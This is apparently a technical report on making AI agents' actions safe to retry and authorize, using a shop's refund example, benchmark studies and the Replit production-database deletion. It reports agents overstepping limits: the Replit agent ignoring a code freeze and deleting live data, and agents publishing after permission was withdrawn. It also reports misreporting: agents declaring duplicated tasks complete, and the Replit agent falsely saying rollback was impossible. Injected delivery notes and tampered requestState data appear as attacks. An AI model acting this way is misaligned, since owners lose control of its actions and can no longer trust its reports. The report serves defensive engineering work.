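Several layers of software may retry the same refund, and an idempotency key prevents duplicates only among attempts that share it. Stripe's libraries can create a key and retry automatically within one call. If those retries also time out, the harness passes the timeout to the model, which may call `issue_refund` again. The library creates a new key for the second call, so the provider may pay the refund twice. Developers whose programs retry across separate calls or restarts therefore have to create and save the key themselves.

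### A key computed from the request

A harness could instead recompute the key from the request whenever it needs it. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this formula:

```
key = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The hash function computes a digest, the payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the time rounded to a fixed interval. The interval's length isn't specified, so the examples here use five minutes. The same inputs give the same key, so a harness that restarts within the interval can recompute it. But the key identifies a particular payload in a particular interval, which isn't the same as identifying one customer's intent.

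| What happens | Does the key change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests the refund again and changes the reason from "arrived broken" to "damaged on arrival" | Yes | Lena may get a second refund |
| The harness tries at 10:04:50 and again at 10:05:10 | Yes | Lena may get a second refund |
| Another agent takes over the case and tries again | Yes | Lena may get a second refund |
| Jonas orders a bag of coffee at 10:01 and an identical one for a friend at 10:03 | No | The shop sends only one bag |

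The last mistake is hard to notice because the service returns the stored success from the first order and the agent tells Jonas that both orders went through.

Longer buckets catch more retries, but they also suppress more genuine second orders, because the formula treats a retry and a genuine repeat alike if their contents match. If requests arrive at random times, the probability that two of them fall into different buckets is the time between them divided by the bucket length. For two requests a minute apart, that is 20 percent with five-minute buckets and under 2 percent with one-hour buckets.

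The wrapper in the paper avoids some of these problems because it computes the key once and reuses it for its own retry. The problems arise when the model proposes the action again and the harness recomputes the key.

The shop would do better to derive the key from something that represents the customer's intention, such as the shopping cart identifier that Stripe suggests. For refunds, the shop could open a numbered case for each broken item and use the case number. A retry would then have the same key even if the reason was reworded or an hour had passed, and two broken mugs would have different keys even if they cost the same. The harness should take the number from the shop's database, because a model might invent a new one for the retry.

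The experiment in the August 2026 paper supports checking before a retry more than it supports the formula. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. After an ambiguous error, their wrapper checked whether the action had taken effect and retried at most once. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent on the first task and from 76 to 20 percent on the second. The agent they compared it with was easy to beat, because they had prompted it to retry without checking and to omit keys.

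No two versions of the agent differed only in their use of idempotency keys, so the experiment can't isolate the keys' effect. In a separate run, blind retries produced duplicates in about 42 percent of cases, the full wrapper in about 28 percent, and a version that checked but never retried in about 20 percent. The wrapper's duplicates suggest that the keys didn't catch every repeat, though the cause isn't clear.

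### Why an MCP request ID cannot serve as the key

Every MCP request already has an ID, but that ID only matches a response to its request. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, if the response stream breaks, the client must send the request again under a new ID, according to Model Context Protocol's change list. For Lena's refund, the server might receive this:

```
id 17:  issue_refund, order 4471, 80 EUR   (connection lost)
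id 18:  issue_refund, order 4471, 80 EUR
```

Two genuine refunds would look the same. The ID can also change when nothing has failed. If the server needs more information, it returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) gives an example in which the call starts as request 1 and finishes as request 2.

The server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and *should* stop work as soon as practical. By then, it may already have sent the refund to the payment provider, so the first refund can go through while the client is requesting the second.

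Earlier versions of MCP let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect what it had missed. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed removing this feature because servers had to keep information about every request across connection failures. Work that must survive a dropped connection has to use tasks instead.

Under the Model Context Protocol's optional *Tasks* extension, the server can answer a call with a task ID, which the client then uses to ask for the result. If the connection drops before the ID arrives, the client doesn't know which task to ask about, and the July redesign removed the method for listing tasks. An earlier proposal, *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), had the client create the ID, so the client would have known it before sending anything. That ID wouldn't have been a full idempotency key either, because the server didn't have to check whether it had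 seen the ID before.

The Agentic AI Foundation points out that MCP's new request model doesn't "make side effects safe to retry". The NSA warns that developers may implement idempotency badly or overlook it. The shop can make refunds idempotent by giving `issue_refund` a key as an ordinary argument, which stays the same when the request ID changes. The harness should fill in the key, and the refund server has to pass it on to the payment provider.

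### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle these failures in LIMBO, an environment that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve task templates include billing several customers and notifying the finance department. The experiments covered 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at a task, with nine models from five providers. The models ran in a minimal harness and in three production harnesses, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

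LIMBO introduces faults at the point where the agent's call reaches the service. Some faults come in pairs that produce the same error, but the action took effect in only one. The grading software uses a record of what each service did, so it counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it. After a timeout, agents took the same first step in 87 percent of matched pairs, compared with 82 percent of repeated runs of a single case, so nothing in the error revealed whether the action had taken effect.

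The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced these results in the minimal harness:

| What went wrong | Could an immediate check reveal it? | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but its acknowledgement got lost | Usually | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded, but the server returned status 500 | Usually | 8% |
| The first request was still in flight | No | 56% |
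| The network delivered the request twice | No, because the agent received no error | 74% |

When an acknowledgement was lost, strong models read the service's records before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 percent of these cases, and in 47 percent when the service returned a misleading status 500.

Checking before retrying failed when the first request was still pending. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout while publishing a post, checked the list of posts, didn't find the new one and published again. The original request then took effect, 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed.

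In all 123 cases where the agent waited at least a minute before resending the request, it produced a duplicate. Nearly every time, the agent had timed the wait from the error, to let the records update, but the action itself hadn't happened yet. About 99 percent of the 84 episodes in which the agent never resent the request ended with exactly one action.

A records page could even lead to more duplicates. When an action took effect despite an error, the strong models duplicated it in 28 to 31 percent of cases if there was a page to check, compared with 13 percent if there was none, because the agents then usually asked the simulated human operator.

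The 74 percent figure for double delivery mainly reflects how many of LIMBO's tools could not recognise a repeat, so it would differ with another set of tools. We can learn little about the models from it. Eight of the nine scored 74 or 75 percent, because an agent that receives no error has no reason to do anything differently.

Across the eight models with complete data, the choice of model accounted for 53 percent of the explained variation in duplicates when a check could reveal the outcome. When no check could, the tool's own rules, such as whether it accepts a key, accounted for 81 percent. In a separate comparison of harnesses, the choice of harness accounted for at most 3 percent.

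The agent would rarely have alerted users to the problem. Of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent ended 90 percent by reporting that the task was complete. In 80 percent of them, it also listed no action as uncertain.

### What changed when every tool accepted a key

In LIMBO, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent action originally accepted an idempotency key. Li then let all eleven accept one and repeated the test with four models. The agents attached keys in 98 percent of episodes with a fault, and the share with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. That share fell from 61 to 9 percent for requests still in flight, and from 74 to 7 percent for double delivery.

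The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In 432 late-request cases, the agent resent the request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent produced duplicates. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and the action ran twice each time. A harness can prevent this by assigning one key to each intended action and replacing any other key the model supplies.

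Automatic retries without idempotency keys did the most damage. When the harness silently resent failed requests, as many software libraries do, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. The model couldn't prevent this because the harness resent the request before the model received any error.

A safety measure can also make a model less cautious. When GPT-6 Sol was told that a wrapper would check the records before repeating a request, it asked for human help in 3 percent of late-request cases instead of 12 percent, and its duplicate rate in those cases rose from 50 to 71 percent. The wrapper's check couldn't detect a request that was still in flight.

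These are failure rates after a deliberate fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in everyday use. The services were simulated, and twelve task templates are a small sample of what agents do. The test with keys on every tool was added to the original plan. But each task told the agent to perform every action exactly once, which ordinary instructions, like Lena's, don't usually do. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent where a check could reveal the outcome, and from 58 to 71 percent for late requests.

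### Why checking first cannot always work

Li also proved two results about retries. The first concerns an action that isn't idempotent and accepts no key. The request times out at time `t0`, and there are two possible worlds:

```
World A: the first request never executes.
World B: the first request executes late, at time t0 + d.

T = the time within which the agent completes the task in World A
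L = the delay before a completed action appears in the records

If the agent acts only on what it observes, and always completes
the task in World A by t0 + T, then it duplicates the action in
World B whenever d > T + L.
```

The proof is short:

1. In World A, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it does this by `t0 + T`.
2. In World B, the first request has not yet appeared in the records at that time, because `d` is greater than `T + L`. The agent has therefore made the same observations in both worlds.
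3. An agent that acts only on its observations also sends the request again in World B.
4. The first request then executes as well, so the action happens twice.

This result also applies to a more capable model, because it would have the same observations. Instead of resending the request, the agent can ask a person, as some agents in the experiment did. It can also wait, if it knows how late a request can execute.

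The second result shows why a key removes the problem:

```
If the service executes each key at most once, returns the original
outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped,
then resending with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives
performs the action exactly once.
```

Every copy of the request has the same key, even if it arrives late or twice, so at most one copy takes effect. The caller retries until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one copy takes effect.

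Real services meet these conditions only in part. The first version of Stripe's API can delete a key after 24 hours, and a retry after that may pay again. If the first attempt ended in status 500, every retry returns the same 500, so the shop never receives the acknowledgement. The key prevents a second payment while Stripe keeps it, but the shop has to find out separately whether the first one went through.

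### Waiting compared with keys

If a service guarantees that no request executes more than two minutes late, the agent can wait two minutes, allow for any delay in the records, and then check whether the action happened. Few services publish such a limit. Li compared waiting with idempotency keys under two conditions. In one, the first request always took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Each cell below shows the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once, followed by the average simulated time.

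| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys, as the agents used them | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |
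| Keys, with a wrapper that attaches them | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

Waiting worked better than idempotency keys when the delay was short and its length was known, because the agents didn't always use their keys correctly. When delays were unpredictable, even waiting an hour did worse than using keys. An hour was long enough in only 82 percent of cases, and in the rest the agent avoided a duplicate only if it never resent the request. The figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait can fail if a request can arrive after the wait ends.

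For Lena's refund, the shop can combine the two methods. The harness sends the request with a saved key and resends it with the same key after a timeout. If it still has no result when the provider's retry period ends, it stops resending the request, and an employee looks up the payment. Until then, the agent should tell Lena that the refund is pending.

### The wrong refund, exactly once

An action isn't safe just because it can run only once, since an idempotency key doesn't show that the first run was right. When Tom asks for the refund on Lena's order, the harness can create a valid key. The provider then pays once and returns the stored confirmation on every retry, but the shop has still acted on a request from someone who had no right to make it. Similarly, if an injected delivery note leads to a refund of 800 euros, the key prevents a retry from doubling the loss, but the shop still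 loses 800 euros.

One of Li's tasks contains the same trap. A billing system has charged a customer twice, and the agent must refund the duplicate charge but not the original. The system can't refund the same charge twice, so the refund is idempotent even without an idempotency key. But an agent can still refund the original charge by mistake, and LIMBO's grading counts this as damage even though it happened only once.

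A key also doesn't guarantee that Lena gets only one refund. If a colleague refunds her by phone while the agent is handling her message, the two requests have different keys, so the provider correctly treats them as separate instructions and runs each exactly once. Lena then gets 160 euros unless both requests go through the refund server's balance check and the server reserves the money before contacting the provider.

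## In what order the checks should run, with one refund followed through all six

That reservation helps only if it comes before the payment. The order of the other controls matters too. No single source gives a sequence for all six, so the one used here is this report's own analysis, though published designs support parts of it. For example, sample code in the UT Austin slides checks a request against the policy before it looks for a person's approval.

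### The refund and its retry

Lena's grinder is broken, and she wants her 80 euros back. The shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above 50 euros. It opened case 2093 when she reported the damage. The harness has already read the order, and that call also went through a policy check first.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Token from the shop's login server | `customer-lena`, through `support-agent` |
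| Tool list | That identity, the task, 42 registered tools | `get_order`, `issue_refund` |
| Content check | Lena's message, the order record, the proposed refund | Risk score 0.03: pass |
| Policy decision | Lena, order 4471, 80 euros, nothing refunded so far | Requires approval |
| Approval | The exact request and its digest | Marta accepts at 10:00, valid until 10:15 |
| Right to act, again | Lena's token, the buyer of order 4471 | Allow |
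| Key lookup | `case-2093` | New |
| Facts, again | Current balance, policy and time, Marta's current role | Allow; reserve 80 euros |
| Execution | 80 euros, order 4471, key `case-2093` | Timeout at 10:01 |
| Result | No confirmation | The agent tells Lena the refund is pending |

The provider has in fact paid, but the confirmation got lost. At 10:02 the harness sends the saved request again, without involving the model:

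| Step | Output at 10:02 |
|---|---|
| Identity | `customer-lena`, through `support-agent` |
| Tool list and content check | No new check, because the harness resends the same call |
| Right to act | Allow |
| Key lookup | An attempt exists, but has no result |
| Approval and facts | Marta's approval and the reserved 80 euros already belong to `case-2093`; refunds are still permitted |
| Execution | The provider recognises the key and returns the original confirmation |
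| Result | One refund of 80 euros, which the agent reports to Lena |

The system has to authenticate the user before building the tool list only if the list depends on who the user is. A shop that offers every customer the same two tools could build the list before anyone logs in. If finance staff use the same agent, a list built before login would either leave out tools they need or show `change_payout_account` to Lena's agent.

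The filter on tool results must run before the model receives the order record. The check on the proposed call could run before or after the policy decision, since either can stop the call. Both should finish before Marta gets the request, so that she sees any warning and doesn't review a refund the shop forbids.

Surapani and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite order for their calendar assistant, where the user reviews an action after the policy has denied it and may approve it once. That user can extend the assistant's authority because she delegated it in the first place, but Marta can't extend the shop's refund policy.

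### Checks that go stale

A policy decision made at 10:00 may be wrong by 10:01. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action that ran. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter. LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run an approved call without rereading the approval or any outside facts.

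Models don't reliably make up for a missing recheck. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose prompts stated the authorization rule, then changed the facts partway through. When the models weren't notified, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when one of their tools could have revealed the change. In a set of coding tasks, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production. A service that checked only the version of the files accepted all 12 attempts to publish there, while one that also checked the permission accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent then published to a test site, which its instructions named as a fallback and for which it still had permission.

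The recheck must also confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a supervisor approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8, and a colleague approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval names the current version, both checks pass even though no live approval covers version 8.

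Even a correct recheck leaves a gap if the facts can change before the action runs. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the check and the write in one indivisible step. If a separate service holds the approvals, it can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. In tests, selecting and checking the evidence this way added less than a millisecond to a typical decision. For Lena's refund, a small gap remains even after the refund server has reserved the money, because the payment happens at another company.

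A guardrail's result can also go out of date. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines actions that were acceptable when a check approved them but not by the time they ran, because the system had changed. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, recommends saving the policy settings that applied when an agent drafted an action. That record helps an investigator work out why the system allowed the action, but it doesn't replace checking the current policy.

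### The right to act comes before the stored result

Suppose Tom asks for the refund on order 4471 a few hours after Lena received it. The harness finds the open case for the grinder and attaches the same key. If the service looks up the key first, it finds the successful refund and returns Lena's confirmation without running the rule that compares Tom with the buyer. No money moves, but Tom learns about Lena's refund.

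Storing results separately for each caller prevents this only if "caller" means the customer. *OpenPort Protocol* stores them under the calling application and the key, and the shop's support agent is a single application serving every customer. *Agent-First Tool API* computes the key from selected fields of the request and returns the stored result for 24 hours by default. Tom's and Lena's requests can be otherwise identical, so they would share a key unless one of those fields identifies the customer.

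But the shop can't run its whole refund policy before the lookup. Once the order database records the refund payment, nothing remains to refund, so the policy would reject Lena's retry instead of returning her confirmation. In the trace, the shop therefore first checks whether Lena may act on this order, then does the lookup. If the refund is unfinished, the shop then checks whether it is still due, ignoring money already reserved for the same case. This split is also the report's own analysis.

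A replayed confirmation also describes only what happened at the time. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the confirmation doesn't prove the goal is still met. If Lena has closed her card account and the bank has sent the money back, the stored result still shows a successful refund.

### When a timeout uses up the approval

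In the UT Austin design, the harness marks the nonce in Marta's approval as used when it checks the approval, before it sends the refund, so that no one can use the approval twice. If the refund attempt times out, the harness also rejects a safe retry, because the retry carries the same nonce.

The harness could ask Marta to approve the refund again, but if the new approval comes with a new idempotency key, Lena may get two refunds because "Different keys do not deduplicate each other" (test prompt in *RetryBench*, 2026). Making the old nonce valid again has the same problem if the retry gets a new key.

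*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure with a 500-dollar transfer. A user confirms the transfer once, and the system issues a single-use token. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. A system that tracks only tokens can issue a second one and pay again, moving 1,000 dollars on one confirmation even though each token was used only once.

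Their solution, CapLease, keeps one lasting record for each authorization and derives the idempotency key from it:

```
key = hash(record identifier, slot number, tool)

issued  ->  prepared  ->  committed
```

The slot number distinguishes the uses that the user has authorized, and Lena's refund has only one. With `case-2093` as the record identifier, the refund would go like this:

1. Marta accepts, and the refund server creates a record with the digest of her request. Its state is "issued".
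2. Just before the first attempt, the server changes the state to "prepared" and saves the key, in one step. This uses up the approval.
3. After the timeout, the harness finds the prepared record and resends the request with the same key. It needs no new approval.
4. When the provider confirms the refund, the server changes the state to "committed".

Marta's approval then permits one refund, however many network requests it takes. If two copies of the harness start at once, only one can move the record from "issued" to "prepared".

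Xu and colleagues ran three model families through 10,152 simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes and found that the agents frequently repeated equivalent calls. An ordinary server database with the same records and transitions protected against replay just as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from the stored state, not the form of the token. If the provider ignores idempotency keys, the stored record still limits how often the shop may start a refund but can't guarantee a single payment.

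A corrected amount needs more care than a retry. If Lena's refund should have been 90 euros, the shop needs a new approval and a new key, but the first request may still be on its way. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps the original reservation while the outcome is unknown. It allows a replacement only when there is proof that the first request had no effect and a block stops that request from arriving later. All 210 trials of Stripe's behaviour matched the paper's predictions. The strictest version of the system, which accepts only requests that match an exact list, reduced the share of useful work the agents completed by 35 to 44 percentage points.

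### When permission disappears between attempts

Suppose the shop suspends all refunds at 10:02 because of fraud. The harness still has no record of whether Lena received her money. If the first request never arrived, a retry with the original key would issue her refund after the suspension began.

Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, simulated a refund with lost confirmations and withdrawn permissions. They combined 14 sequences of events with three kinds of provider and ran four recovery methods on two workflow systems. The two systems gave the same results, so the table shows only one.

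| Recovery method | Handled correctly, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Resend with a new key under the old permission | 30 |
| Check the permission again, then resend with a new key | 36 |
| Resend with the original key | 31 |
| Look up the first refund and never resend | 42 |

Checking permission again prevented unauthorized retries but not duplicates. Keeping the key didn't prevent unauthorized retries, and it prevented duplicates only where the provider supported keys and hadn't yet deleted them. The lookup method prevented both errors but left six cases unresolved, with the money still reserved.

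Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the methods, the simulated provider and the grading rules, and chose the failures. The scores therefore show which errors each method permits, not how often a shop would encounter them. They also didn't test the original key together with a fresh permission check, the combination used in the trace above.

The designs differ on how to handle the suspended refund. In CapLease, a revocation that comes after the record is "prepared" doesn't stop the retry. *AID-Guard* looks up the result and doesn't submit the request again. Marla and Bhatnagar require current permission for every resend, but let the system look up an earlier payment with a separate read-only permission that remains valid during the suspension. Their rule works better in a fraud case, because the shop can find out whether it has paid Lena without risking a new payment. If the provider can't confirm whether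 the payment was made, Lena has to wait.

### MCP's retry with the user's answer

The July 2026 version of MCP makes a retry part of any call that needs an answer from a person. Previously, the server could ask its question while the call stayed open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it ends the call and lets the client start again:

1. The harness calls `issue_refund` as request 1.
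2. The server returns the question "Refund 80 euros on order 4471?" and a block of data named `requestState`, which it will need in order to continue.
3. The harness puts the question to Marta.
4. The harness sends the same call as request 2, with her answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
5. The server issues the refund and returns the result.

Request 2 is a separate request, so the server should check the token, the policy and the order again. It must also treat `requestState` as data an attacker may control. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a server that asks before deleting three files. A malicious client changes the step number in `requestState` from 1 to 2 and substitutes another file. If the server doesn't verify `requestState`, it skips the confirmation and deletes that file.

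The specification requires servers to protect such data against tampering. It also recommends that the data expire quickly and be tied to the logged-in user and the original request. The protocol's Python toolkit, as described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, does this by default in its main server class and allows ten minutes for each round. When the toolkit manages the questions, it also ties each answer to the exact wording of the question, so if the shop rewords its question, the server asks again. If a question included a live exchange rate, its wording could change every round, and the server would keep asking until the client gave up.

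The specification warns that none of these measures limits an answer to a single use. If the connection drops after request 2, the harness may send request 3 with the same answer and the same `requestState`. A server that accepts them as new may pay twice, but one that rejects used data blocks the safe retry, as the used nonce did. Körbächer recommends including a nonce and having the server enforce single use for destructive operations. For a refund that must be safe to retry after a timeout, the server could include `case-2093` in the protected data and also use it as the idempotency key. Request 3 would then return the stored result.

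Marta's answer reaches the server through the client, and the sample client in the toolkit's documentation automatically answers every question with "accept". An "accept" therefore doesn't prove that Marta gave it.

### Whether more layers make up for a weak one

Developers sometimes accept a weak check because other checks back it up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that if two layers each miss 5 percent of attacks and fail independently, only 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. This calculation holds only if both layers test for the same fault and a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely.

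Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested independence on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guard should have blocked. One layer consisted of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows two of the pairs:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
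| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second model caught only about half of what the first one missed. By Yang's measure, two models equaled roughly 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and choosing them from different companies had no clear advantage. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, corrects its own multiplication to account for layers that fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, its formula raises the 0.25 percent to about 1.1 percent.

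The combined miss rate of the text patterns and the model was close to the product of their separate miss rates, but Yang's sample was too small to rule out a meaningful link between their misses. The test also didn't include attackers who adapted to the guards. The patterns missed 53 percent of cases about cloud systems, which they didn't cover well. Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combination. An extra set of patterns cut the first layer's misses by 20 percent but caught none of the cases that groups of three models had let through.

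One judge's score depended heavily on human review. The judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if those referrals counted as caught, and 9.8 percent if they counted as missed. If the reviewer approved most referrals, the real rate would be close to the higher figure.

The problem predates language models: *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also describes a recent study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the expected gain in reliability. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats as an open question whether the protections around agents fail independently enough for layering them to give real assurance.

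Different controls usually fail the other condition, because they don't test for the same fault:

| Fault | Controls that could catch it | Controls that can work correctly and still pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Tom asks for Lena's refund | Authorization; Marta, if she sees who is asking | Authentication, tool list, guardrail, idempotency |
| The harness sends Lena's refund twice | Idempotency | Authentication, tool list, guardrail |
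| A delivery note leads to a refund of 800 euros | Guardrail, authorization, Marta | Authentication, tool list, idempotency |

Suppose a guardrail misses 5 percent of the unsafe calls in its test set, which consists of injected instructions and abusive messages. Suppose also that errors in the order database make the authorization check wrongly allow 5 percent of requests like Tom's. About 5 percent of such requests then succeed, because the guardrail passes practically all polite requests like his. Multiplying the two error rates would give 0.25 percent, which is too low because the guardrail's rate doesn't apply to polite requests. Catching more injected instructions and abusive messages wouldn't reduce the 5 percent.

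The 800-euro refund is the only fault in the table for which multiplying the controls' miss rates might make sense, since three controls could catch it. But a convincing delivery note may cause both the guardrail and Marta to miss it.

To stop more requests like Tom's, the shop needs a second check on who is entitled to the refund. Comparing the customer with the buyer in both the harness and the refund server helps if a request bypasses the harness, but if both read the same incorrect order record, both comparisons will be wrong. Messaging the card's owner before the shop pays would check entitlement using different evidence.

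## Incidents in which one control was trusted to do another's work

The shop's mistakes are easy to trace because the example gives the result of every check. After a real accident, outsiders have to rely on what the parties publish to work out which controls ran. Both the customer and the supplier described what happened in two cases where AI coding agents deleted live databases, one on Replit in July 2025 and the other at PocketOS in April 2026.

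### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build and publish apps by telling an AI agent what they want, known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than 100 hours building an app there and posted about it as he went. By the ninth day, the app's database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. Replit offered no way to enforce one, so the freeze consisted of messages to the agent and a line in its instruction file, `replit.md`. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reported that the line read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The file also told the agent to show every proposed change before making it, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

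During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push` without asking. The command uses the tool Drizzle to make a database's structure match the app's code. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from production, the live system. Masad called this unacceptable in his post, which NDTV reproduced.

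The agent could do this because development and production shared one database. Replit acknowledged the shared database when it later announced separate ones, in a post that PulseAugur excerpts. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined such a set-up.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin reported on 19 July that a rollback had worked, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already said a rollback reverses database changes too. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's explanation that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

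### Where the accounts are uncertain or conflict

In most retellings, `npm run db:push` erased the data. The evidence is the agent's own explanation, which 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes at length. The agent reported that the database already appeared empty before it ran the command, and that it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle had displayed "No changes detected".

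If both details are true, the command may not have erased anything, since a tool that finds nothing to change would normally leave the records alone. An earlier command could have emptied the database. But the agent also wrote, when questioned further, that it had run database commands and destroyed all the production data. Models produce such explanations after the fact, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Masad's post establishes that the agent deleted the data, but not which command did it. According to The Stack, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

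Lemkin is often reported to have warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the accounts also differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr's account connects them to the freeze. In The Register's article, the remark follows a description of a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people, so Lemkin may have been forbidding invented data. The line in `replit.md` is better evidence that the agent had received a clear instruction not to change anything.

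The loss was also smaller than some headlines suggested. According to heise online, Lemkin described the project as a demo app, though one with real data.

### The six questions applied to Replit

Neither Lemkin nor Replit analysed the incident control by control, so this table is an inference from their statements.

| Question | Control in place | Result | What people had assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
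| Who is calling? | The database credential within the agent's reach | The database accepted it | Work in development would reach only test data |
| Which tools can the model see? | No restriction tied to the freeze | The agent could still run commands | The agent would not use them during a freeze |
| Does this look unsafe? | The accounts mention no separate check | No warning | The agent took Drizzle's message as a sign of safety |
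| May this caller do this now? | The permissions of the database credential | The database allowed the deletion | The freeze had withdrawn permission |
| Did a person accept this exact action? | An instruction to ask first | Nobody received a request | The agent would always ask |
| Has this already happened? | No control that mattered here | None | None |

Lemkin relied on the freeze to serve as both authorization and human review. The freeze was clearly worded, but the model received it as text, and nothing outside the model checked the agent's commands against it. Lemkin declared another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke that one too. By his account, this happened within seconds of his posting that nobody could enforce a freeze in such apps.

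The failure was serious because the credential permitted changes to live data. The database had no access to the owner's instruction telling the agent to stop, so it processed the deletion as an ordinary request from a program with the necessary rights.

Drizzle's message also covered less than the agent needed to know. "No changes detected" refers to the structure of the tables, not to whether the records are safe or whether the user has permitted the command.

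Idempotency would not have helped, because preventing a repeat would not have undone the first deletion. The data survived because Replit had kept an earlier version. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, describes these versions as checkpoints that include code and data.

### What would have stopped the deletion

The UT Austin slides on authorization list four things that were missing, each with a remedy:

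| Missing on the day | Remedy in the slides |
|---|---|
| A freeze that the model could not ignore | A policy check in code that rejects the request |
| Separate access to development and production | Credentials limited by the consequences of an action |
| A person who saw the exact database change | Approval tied to a digest of the prepared request |
| A record other than the agent's own account | A receipt that someone compares with the real outcome |

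Separate credentials are the strongest single remedy. If the agent had held a credential only for a development database, and had no other route to the live one, it could have destroyed test data but not the records of executives and companies. This protection wouldn't have depended on which command caused the deletion, or on anyone recognising a dangerous command or remembering to declare a freeze.

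A policy check could also have worked, but only if it covered commands as well as code edits. A receipt would have shown Lemkin what happened but would not have prevented it.

Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Masad announced that Replit would create separate development and production databases for each app and restrict the agent to the development one by default. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation on rollbacks, and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. For production databases, Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

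The separation may not cover a database that a developer connects by hand. According to Replit's documentation, an app with its own connection string (the address and password for a database) may use that database instead of the built-in one. A developer who gave the agent the string for a live database could recreate the old problem.

Several popular remedies would have helped less. Lemkin had already given the agent a plain instruction, and a more emphatic one would still have been text that the agent could disregard. A discussion mode protects an app while it is on, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze, because the user has to leave it to build anything. Better backups would have shortened the recovery but not prevented the deletion.

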